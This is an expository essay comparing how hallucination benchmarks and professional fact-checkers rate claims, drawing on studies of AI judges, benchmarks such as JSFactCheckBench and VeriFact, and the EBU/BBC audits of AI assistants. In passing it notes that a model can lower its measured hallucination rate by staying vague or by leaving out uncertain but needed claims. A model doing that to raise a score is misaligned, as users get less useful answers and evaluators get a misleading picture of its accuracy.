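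Another critic, Ana Marie Cox, objected in Columbia Journalism Review's *Post public editor* (2019) that Pinocchios make the degree of truth seem like all that matters about a claim. The boast about environmental awards got four Pinocchios, while an assurance about election security that Cox considered far more dangerous appeared only in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims, without a rating. Kessler told Cox that the Pinocchio was "a marketing gimmick", but also that the team could spend hours debating whether a claim deserved three or four.

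Cox wanted fact-checkers to give readers an overall picture and warn them about the motives of those who mislead them, instead of measuring each claim so finely. Jackson's objection is more relevant to benchmarks. A vague rating does limited damage when an article below it explains what was wrong with the statement. But a benchmark's score is calculated from the labels alone, so nobody can tell from it whether an answer was inaccurate, incomplete or merely unproven.

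### Who has to prove what

PolitiFact and the *Post* both place the burden of proof on the speaker, so they can rate a claim badly without showing that it is false. The *Post* softened this by asking what a reasonable person would conclude and not demanding complete proof. When Bernie Sanders said that millions of Americans "work two jobs to survive", the *Post* conceded that eight million people had more than one job, but called the statement misleading. Kessler told Cox this was because Sanders couldn't know whether those people needed two jobs to survive.

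Other fact-checkers have a separate verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Snopes rates a claim Unproven when the evidence is inconclusive or contradictory, so that its checkers can't call the claim true or false. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* rates statements Unfounded when they don't have enough evidence behind them. The *Post* could also withhold a rating, as it did in 2019 for Trump's claim about a record number of firearms prosecutions, partly because researchers' counts were 20% lower than the Justice Department's.

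Benchmark makers face the same choice. FActScore and SAFE label each relevant claim as supported or not supported, and every unsupported claim counts against the answer. FEVER, a 2018 dataset by Thorne and colleagues, has three labels, for claims that Wikipedia supports, claims that it refutes, and claims on which it has too little information. AVeriTeC, which Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos built from real fact-checks in 2023, adds a fourth label for claims that have conflicting evidence or are cherry-picked, so completeness again affects the verdict. NewsBench is the most lenient of these towards the system, since it counts only clear contradictions as false.

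Counting unproven claims as errors can multiply an error rate several times. Suppose a checker finds that the evidence supports 80 of an answer's 100 claims, refutes 5 and does not settle the other 15. The error rate is 5% if only the refuted claims count as errors and 20% if the unproven ones count too.

| Treatment of the 15 unproven claims | Claim-level hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as false | 20 / 100 = 20% |
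| Count them as not false | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| Leave them out | 5 / 85 = 5.9% |

The stricter treatment makes sense for someone who will act on the answer. A patient has reason to distrust a dosage that no source confirms, even if no source contradicts it. But the rule is harsher in a benchmark than in journalism. PolitiFact's reporters ask the speaker for evidence before they count a lack of evidence against the claim, whereas a benchmark typically only searches a fixed source or the web. If a model correctly writes that a little-known botanist was born in Leeds, a benchmark that checks only Wikipedia will mark the claim "not supported" if the botanist's article gives no birthplace.

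### Why a verdict needs a date

On September 20, 2009, Barack Obama said in a television interview that the Chicago White Sox could still mathematically reach the baseball playoffs. PolitiFact rated the statement True. Two weeks later the team's season was over, so the same statement would have been false.

The evidence can also change while the facts stay the same. In 2018 astronomers knew of 62 moons of Saturn, and by March 2025 they had confirmed 274. Nearly all of those moons were there in 2018, but a fact-checker that year would have rejected a claim of 274. A verdict therefore needs a date for the claim and a date for the evidence.

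Under the principles Adair set out, PolitiFact judges a statement as of the time it was made, using the information available then. This is fair to the speaker, who could not have known what others discovered later. The *Post* held that a fact-check is never really finished, and would revise a rating when new information changed its factual basis. This policy is better for readers who want to know what is true.

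A benchmark with a reference answer from 2018 would mark 62 moons for Saturn as correct and the newer count of 274 as wrong. Some benchmarks, such as JSFactCheckBench, therefore specify reference times. The date of the model's answer also matters, because a model that can search the web may correctly change its answer from one month to the next.

### Factual correctness and faithfulness

Even with a dated reference, a judge needs a rule for details that the reference doesn't mention. Valjakka and colleagues define two criteria for a hallucinated answer. Let *R* be the set of reference answers to a question. Then *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* gives enough evidence for a claim *c*, *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* contradicts *c*, and *R* ⊭ *c* means that *R* doesn't support *c*.

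- **Faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊭ *c*.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or any specific, verifiable claim that is untrue.

A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, so the faithfulness criterion is stricter about additions. For the *Frankenstein* question, with "Mary Shelley" as the reference, they give these verdicts:

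| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | Passes | Passes |
| Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818 | Hallucination | Passes |
| Mary Shelley, who published it in 1850 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Jane Austen | Hallucination | Hallucination |

They differ only in the second row, where a correct answer adds a true detail. Language models often add details, so this row can contain a large share of the answers.

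To measure the effect, the researchers drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA in roughly equal numbers. Three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered each question, for a total of 900 answers. A human annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, first comparing it with the reference and then consulting Wikipedia or the web if the reference didn't settle the matter. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two annotators agreed on 271 of these (90.3%), for a kappa of 0.81. Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, with a kappa of 0.69.

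Seven AI judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The first prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The second told the judge to look for contradictions and false specific details, and not to count correct additions as hallucinations. The results below are for Llama-3-8B's answers, 44.7% of which the human annotator had labelled as hallucinations. The excess is the judge's answer-level hallucination rate minus the human's, in percentage points.

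| AI judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt | Excess, faithfulness prompt | Excess, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.78 | +36 | +2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.76 | +22 | −2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 | 0.66 | +15 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.76 | +4 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.59 | +13 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.48 | +28 | +2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | +8 | −24 |

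GPT-5.4 labelled 81% of the same 300 answers as hallucinations under one prompt and 47% under the other. The difference was even larger for Mistral-7B's 300 answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of them as hallucinations, and its agreement with the human was barely above chance (kappa = 0.02).

The correctness prompt was also longer and set out the decision step by step, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. The added structure brought no detectable improvement, and the shorter correctness prompt did no worse. They also removed the extra details from answers graded under the faithfulness prompt, and the share of correct answers wrongly labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Additions to correct answers therefore explain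 much of the excess, but not all.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less than GPT-5.4, with its kappa rising by 0.01 to 0.05 depending on which model had written the answers. The first prompt explicitly asked for unsupported claims, so GPT-5.4 may have followed it more literally while Opus let true additions pass. Opus was therefore not necessarily the better judge under that prompt, and the study does not establish why the two differ. A benchmark maker who switched judges but kept the same prompt could get a very different rate.

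Llama-3-8B was the exception among the judges. Under the correctness prompt, it missed 85 hallucinations in its own answers and 117 in Mistral-7B's. It had passed a test of the rule on simple cases, but a clear definition does little to help a judge that can't recognise a false date.

Older automatic methods did poorly too. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, reached a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48 even at its most favorable cut-off. A model trained to decide whether one text implies another reached only 0.03 to 0.05 at its standard cut-off. It rejected nearly everything, since a two-word reference can't imply a whole sentence.

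The annotators followed the same criterion as the second prompt, so their labels favour it. The rise in kappa shows that the judges had been applying a different definition, but not that factual correctness is the better definition.

Other features of the study also make it unwise to generalise the numbers. The questions were in English with short references, and the models that answered them were small and are now old. The main results rely on one annotator's labels, and nobody adjudicated the disagreements with the second annotator. A length limit also cut off 258 of the 900 answers. For GPT-5.4 with the correctness prompt, kappa was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on truncated ones. Length seems to be the main reason for this gap, because agreement also fell as complete answers got longer. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and 18–19% of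 the longest complete ones. The labels are therefore least certain for long answers, where additions are most common.

### A vague claim

Vague statements are hard to judge under either definition. Suppose a model writes, "Most states openly say that they gather intelligence abroad." If "states" means the 193 members of the United Nations, "most" means at least 97 of them. But "openly say" could mean different things. A checker who accepts a published law setting up a foreign intelligence service will count more countries than one who requires a minister's admission.

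PolitiFact's editors would want the speaker to provide evidence, and could lower the claim's rating if the speaker provided none. Snopes might rate it Unproven. On a benchmark with two labels, the claim would count as unsupported unless the search found a source making the same generalisation, and a newspaper column repeating the phrase might be enough. Under FEVER's labels, the natural choice is Not Enough Info.

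Valjakka and colleagues' criteria for faithfulness and factual correctness would probably give opposite verdicts on a vague claim that the reference doesn't mention. The claim is a hallucination under faithfulness, but under factual correctness their annotators labeled a vague statement a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific, verifiable falsehood. Annotators might disagree about whether "most" is specific enough to check. If they let the claim pass, the answer counts as free of hallucination even though nobody has established that it is true.

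Because of this leniency, a model is not penalized for expressing uncertainty, since "I am not sure" asserts nothing false. The leniency also rewards vagueness. A model that dates *Frankenstein* to "the nineteenth century" is less likely to be wrong than one that names a year. Vaguer answers can therefore lower a model's hallucination rate even when the model has no more information about the book.

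## What claim-by-claim checking leaves out

Besides handling vague statements badly, a claim-by-claim score can miss several ways an answer misleads its reader, even when a judge gives every claim the right verdict. For example, the answer to "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?" is yes, but the hospital may charge for treatment, so "yes" alone could mislead.

| What the score misses | Answer | Claims judged true |
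|---|---|---|
| Missing context | "The ambulance is free." | 1 of 1 |
| A false impression built from true statements | "Dial 119 for an ambulance. Patients often get a bill afterwards." | 2 of 2 |
| The importance of an error | "There is normally a fee," followed by nine correct details about the service | 9 of 10 |
| A statement dropped as uncheckable | "Dial 119. The charges are excessive." | 1 of 1 |

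Someone who reads only that the ambulance is free may not expect the hospital's bill. Mentioning the bill right after the phone number makes it sound like a charge for the ride. The answer with nine correct details scores 90% even though it gets the question wrong. An extractor may skip the sentence containing "excessive" because the word has no agreed standard, but a reader will still gather from that sentence that ambulances cost money.

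### True statements that mislead

In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT wrote that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. A reader would conclude that climate change had worsened about one event in nine. But the researchers behind these figures had recorded 219 events and had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The case comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

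A typical extractor would split the sentence into two claims, that there were 219 extreme weather events and that climate change intensified 25 of them. The evidence supports both. A strict checker might object to the word "analysed", but removing it would make every part of the sentence accurate and leave the whole just as misleading. The sentence would then score 100% claim by claim, though a PolitiFact editor could reasonably rate it Half True.

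Getting the order of events wrong can mislead too. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. Police had in fact reopened it during his appeal. The BBC's reviewer called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". An extractor could reduce ChatGPT's sentence to "Merseyside Police reopened the investigation", which is true but omits the timing.

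*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether automatic checkers notice such changes. A language model split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into a list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence.

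The researchers controlled how far each list was out of order, measured as the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A list of *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In the easiest version 80–90% of pairs were reversed, and in the hardest only 5–15%. Two annotators read 200 of the shuffled summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

A checker then scored the accurate and shuffled summaries against the original book or script. The results below, averaged over the four levels of difficulty, can be read as the chance that an accurate summary scores higher than a shuffled one. Guessing would give 50%.

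| Checker | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Judges each atomic claim | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Judges each sentence | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reads the whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Judges each claim and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge here, so the same model did worse when it was given the claims separately. A stronger judge would not solve this, because the list of claims no longer contains the order of events. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, separates events from descriptions, checks both, and lowers the score for events if their order differs from the source. In effect, it treats "A happened before B" as another claim.

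Even so, DoveScore was barely better than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary, and neither did well. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and would probably detect more of the changes when reading whole texts. The summaries were also deliberate distortions of fiction, so we can't infer from the experiment how often AI systems mislead people this way in ordinary use.

### Measuring omissions

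An answer's precision is the share of its claims that are true. To detect omissions, a benchmark must also measure recall, which is how much of the necessary information the answer contains. Measuring recall therefore requires someone to decide what information is necessary.

SAFE's target number of facts, *K*, takes the place of that decision. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *N* the number of relevant claims that are not supported. Then

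P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where *P* is precision, *R* is recall, and the score is zero if *S* is zero. An answer with *K* supported facts gets full marks for recall, whichever facts they are.

Which answer scores higher can depend on *K*. For example, one model might give 20 claims, all supported, and another might give 80 claims, 60 of them supported.

| Answer | Precision | F1@20 | F1@60 |
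|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 claims supported | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60 of 80 claims supported | 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The shorter answer scores higher with a target of 20 facts, and the longer one scores higher with a target of 60. Neither target suits every question, since even 20 facts are too many for "Who is the Pope?" and a history of the papacy needs more than 20.

In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the target number with a list of reference facts for each question, and measure recall as the share of those facts that a model's answer covers. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions. For 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, they collected answers from four leading models of the time, extracted the claims, and kept those that a web search supported. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, and their reference facts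 came from popular answers there.

One question was why English is not the official language of the United States. Llama-3.1-70B replied that English is the most widely used language but that the country has no official one. (This was accurate until an executive order made English official in March 2025.) The answer's precision was 100%, but it did not explain why there was no official language. Its recall was 34% against a reference list that included political resistance and concerns about discrimination.

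Of the twelve models tested, Qwen2.5-32B almost matched GPT-4o's precision (82.8% against 83.3%) but had lower recall (44.1% against 52.4%). These models are now old, but the comparison shows that two systems with nearly the same error rate can differ in how much information they give the user.

The recall figures depend heavily on who supplied the reference facts. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts on the chatbot questions, where the reference list drew partly on its own answers, and 17% on the Reddit questions. None of the twelve models exceeded 18% on Reddit. It seems unlikely that the models left out more than four-fifths of what a reader needed. The researchers attribute the low Reddit figures to people's answers being much more varied than models' answers. Knowing how much of the list a single good Reddit answer covers would help in interpreting the 17%.

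A reference list also works only for questions with a limited set of relevant facts. The researchers removed questions such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because nobody could list all the acceptable content.

Sometimes the answer contains the necessary context, but the checker loses it when extracting claims. The same researchers examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 questions. Annotators found 12.7% of them incomplete, and about half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For example, one model had written that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted only the fall in price. In a separate set of answers, chosen because such problems were common, annotators restored the missing context. When the researchers rechecked the repaired claims, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them.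 The number of supported claims fell sharply and more claims were contradicted, so incomplete extraction had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

### Direct answers and side details

An average over claims gives a wrong answer to the user's question the same weight as a wrong date in an aside. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) measured what share of an answer each kind of claim makes up. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, starts from 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. Two models, drawn from a pool of eleven, answered each question, and another model split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims.

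Three professional annotators then judged every claim. They used up to ten web pages per claim, all from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. The list excluded two fact-checking sites so that nobody could copy an existing verdict. For each claim, the annotators recorded the evidence, its date and the claim's importance. A "main" claim directly answers all or part of the question, a "sub" claim gives related information, and an "irrelevant" claim does neither. Annotation cost about $7.50 per claim.

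| | Main | Sub | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 |
| Not enough information | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 |
| Unevaluable | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 |
| Total | 483 (25.2%) | 1,250 (65.3%) | 180 (9.4%) | 1,913 |

Only a quarter of the claims directly answer the question, or about three of the eleven in a typical answer. If those three are false and the other eight are true, the answer scores 73%. An answer that gets the question right but makes three mistakes in side details gets the same score.

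Across the whole benchmark, however, the models were about equally accurate on main claims and sub claims. Of the claims that the evidence settled, it refuted 22% of the main ones (70 of 320) and 22% of the sub ones (172 of 797). Giving main claims more weight would therefore barely change the overall error rate. But it could greatly change the scores of individual answers, and it would change the comparison between two models if one made its mistakes mostly in main claims.

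Importance made more difference when models did the checking. Niwa and colleagues removed the unevaluable claims and asked six models to label the remaining 1,738. The figures below show the percentage of claims each model labelled correctly when given the claim and the text of the page that the annotators had relied on.

| Model used as checker | All claims | Main | Sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
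| GPT-5.1 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9 | 64.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8 | 56.3 | 68.7 |

All six models did worse on main claims than on sub claims. The gap was statistically significant for three of them (Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow). The two kinds of claim have nearly the same mix of labels, so the label mix does not explain the gap. The questions came from rumours, so the direct answer may be the most contested part.

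Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the AI judges, though its lead over the next three models was not significant. On main claims, it did worst of those four, and significantly worse than GPT-5.1. A test that weights all claims equally can therefore favour a judge that is weaker on the claims users care about most.

The benchmark also shows that giving the judge more context is only a partial remedy. A judge needs to see the whole answer to notice that true statements together create a false impression. But when the researchers added the question and full answer to the prompt, the four small open models accepted almost every claim. Given the relevant passage, LLM-jp-4 called 54% of claims supported without the surrounding answer and 93% with it, despite an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence. The verdicts of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less.

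The six models' F1 scores were also closer together when researchers gave them only the passage that settled the claim (0.69 to 0.77) than when they had to find the evidence among up to ten pages (0.46 to 0.71). Stating the date of the evidence made a significant difference for only three of the models, though nearly half of the questions had answers that could change over time.

### Statements that drop out of the count

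The 175 unevaluable claims in JSFactCheckBench had no effect on the models' scores. Some were value judgements, such as a call for the government to be more transparent. Others were conditional predictions or remarks by a model about what it could not discuss. The rest used words like "large" or "sufficient" without a standard of comparison. One claim was that Japan allocates a large budget to scholarships for foreign students. The annotators would have checked it if it had included a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen.

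The share of uncheckable statements in the original answers was probably higher than 9.1%. The model that extracted the claims had already tried to make each one verifiable, and a claim counted as uncheckable only if all three annotators labeled it that way. Most of the dropped claims were side details or irrelevant, but 23 were main claims, so part of the reply to the question went unchecked in some answers.

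A system can benefit from this without inventing anything. In the EBU's audit, ChatGPT wrote that Trump had calculated tariffs by "simplistic, even flawed" methods and attributed this to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. A checker could test whether RTBF had written this, but if the extractor drops both the opinion and the attribution, there is no claim left to mark as an error.

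*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring neutrality separately. Its factuality score excludes opinions and covers only claims specific enough to verify, while a different judge checks the same answers for politically slanted framing.

### Journalists' ratings of whole answers

Instead of adding up claims, evaluators can ask a person what is wrong with an answer. The BBC did this in an audit published in February 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news, and had journalists who knew each subject review the replies, as Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab. According to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries*, 51% of the answers had significant problems, and 19% of those that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

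The EBU and the BBC then organised a larger version with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. They asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The broadcasters collected the answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated them.

The journalists checked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorialising, and whether a non-expert had enough context to understand it. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead the reader. Their instructions were to judge by the facts on the day the assistant answered.

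| Audit | Answers | Any significant problem | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first round | 362 | 51% | 31% | 22% |
| BBC, second round | 237 | 37% | 25% | 13% |
| All 22 broadcasters | 2,709 | 45% | 20% | 14% |

In the full audit, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. A test that looked only for significant factual errors would therefore have missed more than half of the answers with significant problems. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. Six percent of answers significantly confused fact with opinion, and there was significant editorialising in 6% of the answers that used the broadcasters' content.

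Gemini accounts for much of the gap between 45% and 20%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, often because it named a broadcaster without linking to anything, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. But excluding direct quotations, Gemini had the lowest share of answers with significant inaccuracies, at 14%. A reader who needs to verify an answer would therefore rank the assistants differently from one who only wants to know whether it is true.

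Copilot was about as accurate as the other three, but 23% of its answers lacked important context, compared with 10–13% for the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's short answers. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked about the salvage of the yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot did not mention that a diver had died during preparations a month earlier, which had considerably delayed the work.

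The assistants appear to have improved in the months between the two BBC rounds, more on context than on accuracy. But the questions changed between rounds, and so did some of the products, because the first round included paid versions. All these systems have since been replaced or updated, so the percentages do not describe current assistants.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the audits:

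- The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer, because the organisers had removed the names. This reduces the risk of favouritism between companies. But they knew they were judging AI, and they had no human-written answers mixed in for comparison, so a general prejudice against AI could have affected every rating.
- The broadcasters have an interest in the result. They compete with assistants for readers, and the EBU's report calls for publishers to have more control over their content and for regulators to act. Some of the criteria also concern harm to the broadcasters' own reputations.
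- The organisers chose the questions. They began with real search queries and did not select for difficulty, but they preferred topics that most of the broadcasters had covered. The prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing errors more likely.

Raters' standards may have varied too. The share of answers with any significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Project teams checked every significant problem that a journalist reported, but languages, sources and answers also differed, so it is unclear how much of the range comes from stricter raters. The range was wide for both accuracy (8% to 40%) and context (4% to 24%), so professionals' accuracy ratings are not obviously more stable than their judgements about missing context.

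### The case for a narrow score

Some benchmark makers choose not to measure omissions. Liu and colleagues measure only precision with TriQua because, they argue, choosing a target number of facts or a list of reference facts adds subjectivity. This is reasonable, since two laboratories with the same extractor, judge and evidence can expect similar results when they check whether the evidence supports a claim. If each also has to decide what a good answer would have mentioned, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

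Some evidence suggests that omissions are hard to judge consistently. In the VeriFact study, Liu and colleagues asked three models to find claims that had lost necessary context, and to find relations between facts that the extractor had missed. Agreement between a single model and the combined human labels was low, with an average kappa of 0.33. This task was easier than deciding what an entire answer should have included, because the original text was available for comparison.

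A model can raise its score on claim-by-claim checking by leaving out uncertain claims, including those needed to answer the user's question. Comparing models on answers of similar length would reduce this effect but would not show whether the answers included the right facts.

Repeatability is a weaker reason for leaving importance out of a benchmark than for leaving out omissions. When two more annotators relabelled 50 claims from JSFactCheckBench, all three sets of labels agreed on importance for 96% of the claims and on truth for 94%. Annotators judged importance by a simple rule, asking only whether the claim would stand on its own as an answer to the question. A benchmark could keep its existing score and add a separate error rate for direct answers, which would require one more label per claim.

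## How far professional fact-checkers agree

The annotators who agreed so closely on whether claims in JSFactCheckBench were true had the same instructions, approved websites and labels. Fact-checking organisations share none of these, and each chooses its own claims and finds its own evidence, so agreement between them is a harder test of how much a verdict depends on who gives it.

Some researchers look for claims that two organisations have both checked and compare the published verdicts, which reflect the work of reporters and editors. Others hire several professionals to rate the same items independently, which leaves out the newsroom's reporting and editing but ensures that everyone judges the same thing.

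### How few claims two organisations both check

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Only about one statement in ten was checked by both. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts behind this figure. PolitiFact made 1,178 checks and the *Post* made 325, with 77 statements in common. Those 77 are 7% of PolitiFact's checks but 24% of the *Post*'s.

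Lee and colleagues made a larger comparison, of Snopes and PolitiFact fact-checks from 2016 to 2022. Markowitz and colleagues started from PolitiFact's checks of Donald Trump during his first presidency and looked for the same statements in other fact-checkers' work.

| Starting from | Also checked by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, 2016 candidates | *The Washington Post* | 7% |
| *The Washington Post*, 2016 candidates | PolitiFact | 24% |
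| Snopes, all subjects | PolitiFact | 6% |
| PolitiFact, 100 Trump statements | Snopes | 8% |
| PolitiFact, 100 Trump statements | FactCheck.org | 21% |
| PolitiFact, 513 Trump statements rated Half True or worse | *The Washington Post* | 77% |

The last figure is exceptional because the *Post* tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made in office, and its database reached 30,573 entries. Even so, 116 of PolitiFact's 513 statements were not in it.

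Most published verdicts therefore concern claims that no other organisation has checked. The agreement studies cover only the minority of claims that two newsrooms both checked, and these are probably more prominent than the rest.

Deciding whether two articles check the same claim also takes judgement. Markowitz and colleagues had two coders look for a shared phrase, the same topic, and dates within three days of each other. The coders agreed on 92.8% of the 513 statements, for an alpha of 0.80. Lee and colleagues used a program that compares the words in two claims and gives rare words more weight. On pairs that Lim's raters had labelled, 75% of the program's matches were correct, and it found 69% of the true matches. Any study that matches claims across fact-checkers will therefore count some differences between claims as differences between fact-checkers.

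### Agreement on a rating scale

PolitiFact and the *Post* gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of Lim's 77 statements, or 64%, for a kappa of 0.47. These figures appear in Arnold (2024), *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective*, a conservative opinion article critical of fact-checkers. Together they imply that the two organisations would have agreed on about 31% of the statements by chance:

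(0.636 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314) = 0.47

Lim's 2017 working paper had reported a kappa of 0.52. Its abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution post *Checking how fact-checkers check*, described this as "little agreement" and far below what social scientists accept when they code texts. The two kappas come from different samples. According to Poynter, the working paper covered January 2014 to Election Day 2016 and matched about 71 statements, though its own counts varied between 65 and 71. The published version went back to September 2013 and included 85 more checks from the *Post*. The change in kappa is also too small to matter. With 77 statements, about three more agreements would raise it from 0.47 to 0.52, and its margin of error is about ±0.16.

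Lim's published summary was milder than the first, although kappa had fallen. In it, Lim reported that the two organisations did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but agreed much less on ratings such as Half True and Mostly False.

The working paper also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", a finding that attracted headlines. Poynter went through the paper's tables and found no statement that one organisation had rated fully true and the other had given either of its two worst ratings. The opposites appeared because Lim split each scale in two. One side held True, Mostly True and Half True for PolitiFact, and the Geppetto Checkmark, One Pinocchio and Two Pinocchios for the *Post*. The other side held all the remaining ratings. A statement rated Half True by PolitiFact and Three Pinocchios by the *Post* therefore counted as a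 contradiction, although the ratings are neighbours on the five-point scale. Poynter counted 15 contradictions produced this way, and in at least seven of them the ratings were only one step apart.

Even the five-point comparison depends on a conversion that neither organisation has endorsed. Angie Holan told Poynter that One Pinocchio could be equivalent to Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to Half True or Mostly False. If so, some of the 28 differences in Lim's sample come from the conversion. Ordinary kappa also counts a difference between Half True and Mostly True as heavily as one between True and False, which makes the organisations look further apart than they were.

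Markowitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter ratings and the *Post*'s Pinocchio ratings for 109 of Trump's statements that both organisations had rated. A correlation of 0 would mean that the ratings were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. One organisation's ratings therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's (0.45² ≈ 0.20). Most differences were of one category, and only six were of two. The *Post* nearly always gave a matching number of Pinocchios to statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the number it gave to those rated Half True looked almost random.

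The correlation would probably have been higher across the whole scale. The *Post*'s database held only statements rated two to four Pinocchios, and Markowitz and colleagues compared them only with statements that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse. Restricting the range like this usually weakens a correlation, just as height predicts weight less well among tall people than among people of all heights.

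Both studies found the least agreement in the middle of the scale. This is partly because an editor can misjudge an outright falsehood in only one direction, but can rate a half-truth too high or too low. The middle ratings also combine inaccuracy with missing context, so two editors who accept the same facts can still weigh them differently.

### Agreement on true or false

Fact-checkers appear to agree far more often when researchers ask only whether a claim is accurate, not how accurate it is. Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, studied claims in television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Post* had checked, and reported a high level of consistency in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*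 shows agreement of 95% to 100% for every combination of organisations, based on 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012.

Amazeen counted all degrees of inaccuracy as the same verdict, so ratings of Mostly False and Pants on Fire would count as agreement. Amazeen told Poynter that the rating scales did not match well enough for a finer comparison, since One Pinocchio does not consistently correspond to Mostly True.

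Percentages this high can overstate agreement, because fact-checkers mostly check claims they already suspect, and two organisations that rate most claims inaccurate will often agree by chance. If each called 95% of the claims inaccurate at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Observed agreement of 98% would then give a kappa of 0.79, and agreement of 95% would give 0.47, the same kappa as in Lim's sample. The share of inaccurate claims in the advertisements may differ from 95%, but it is likely to be high given how the organisations select claims.

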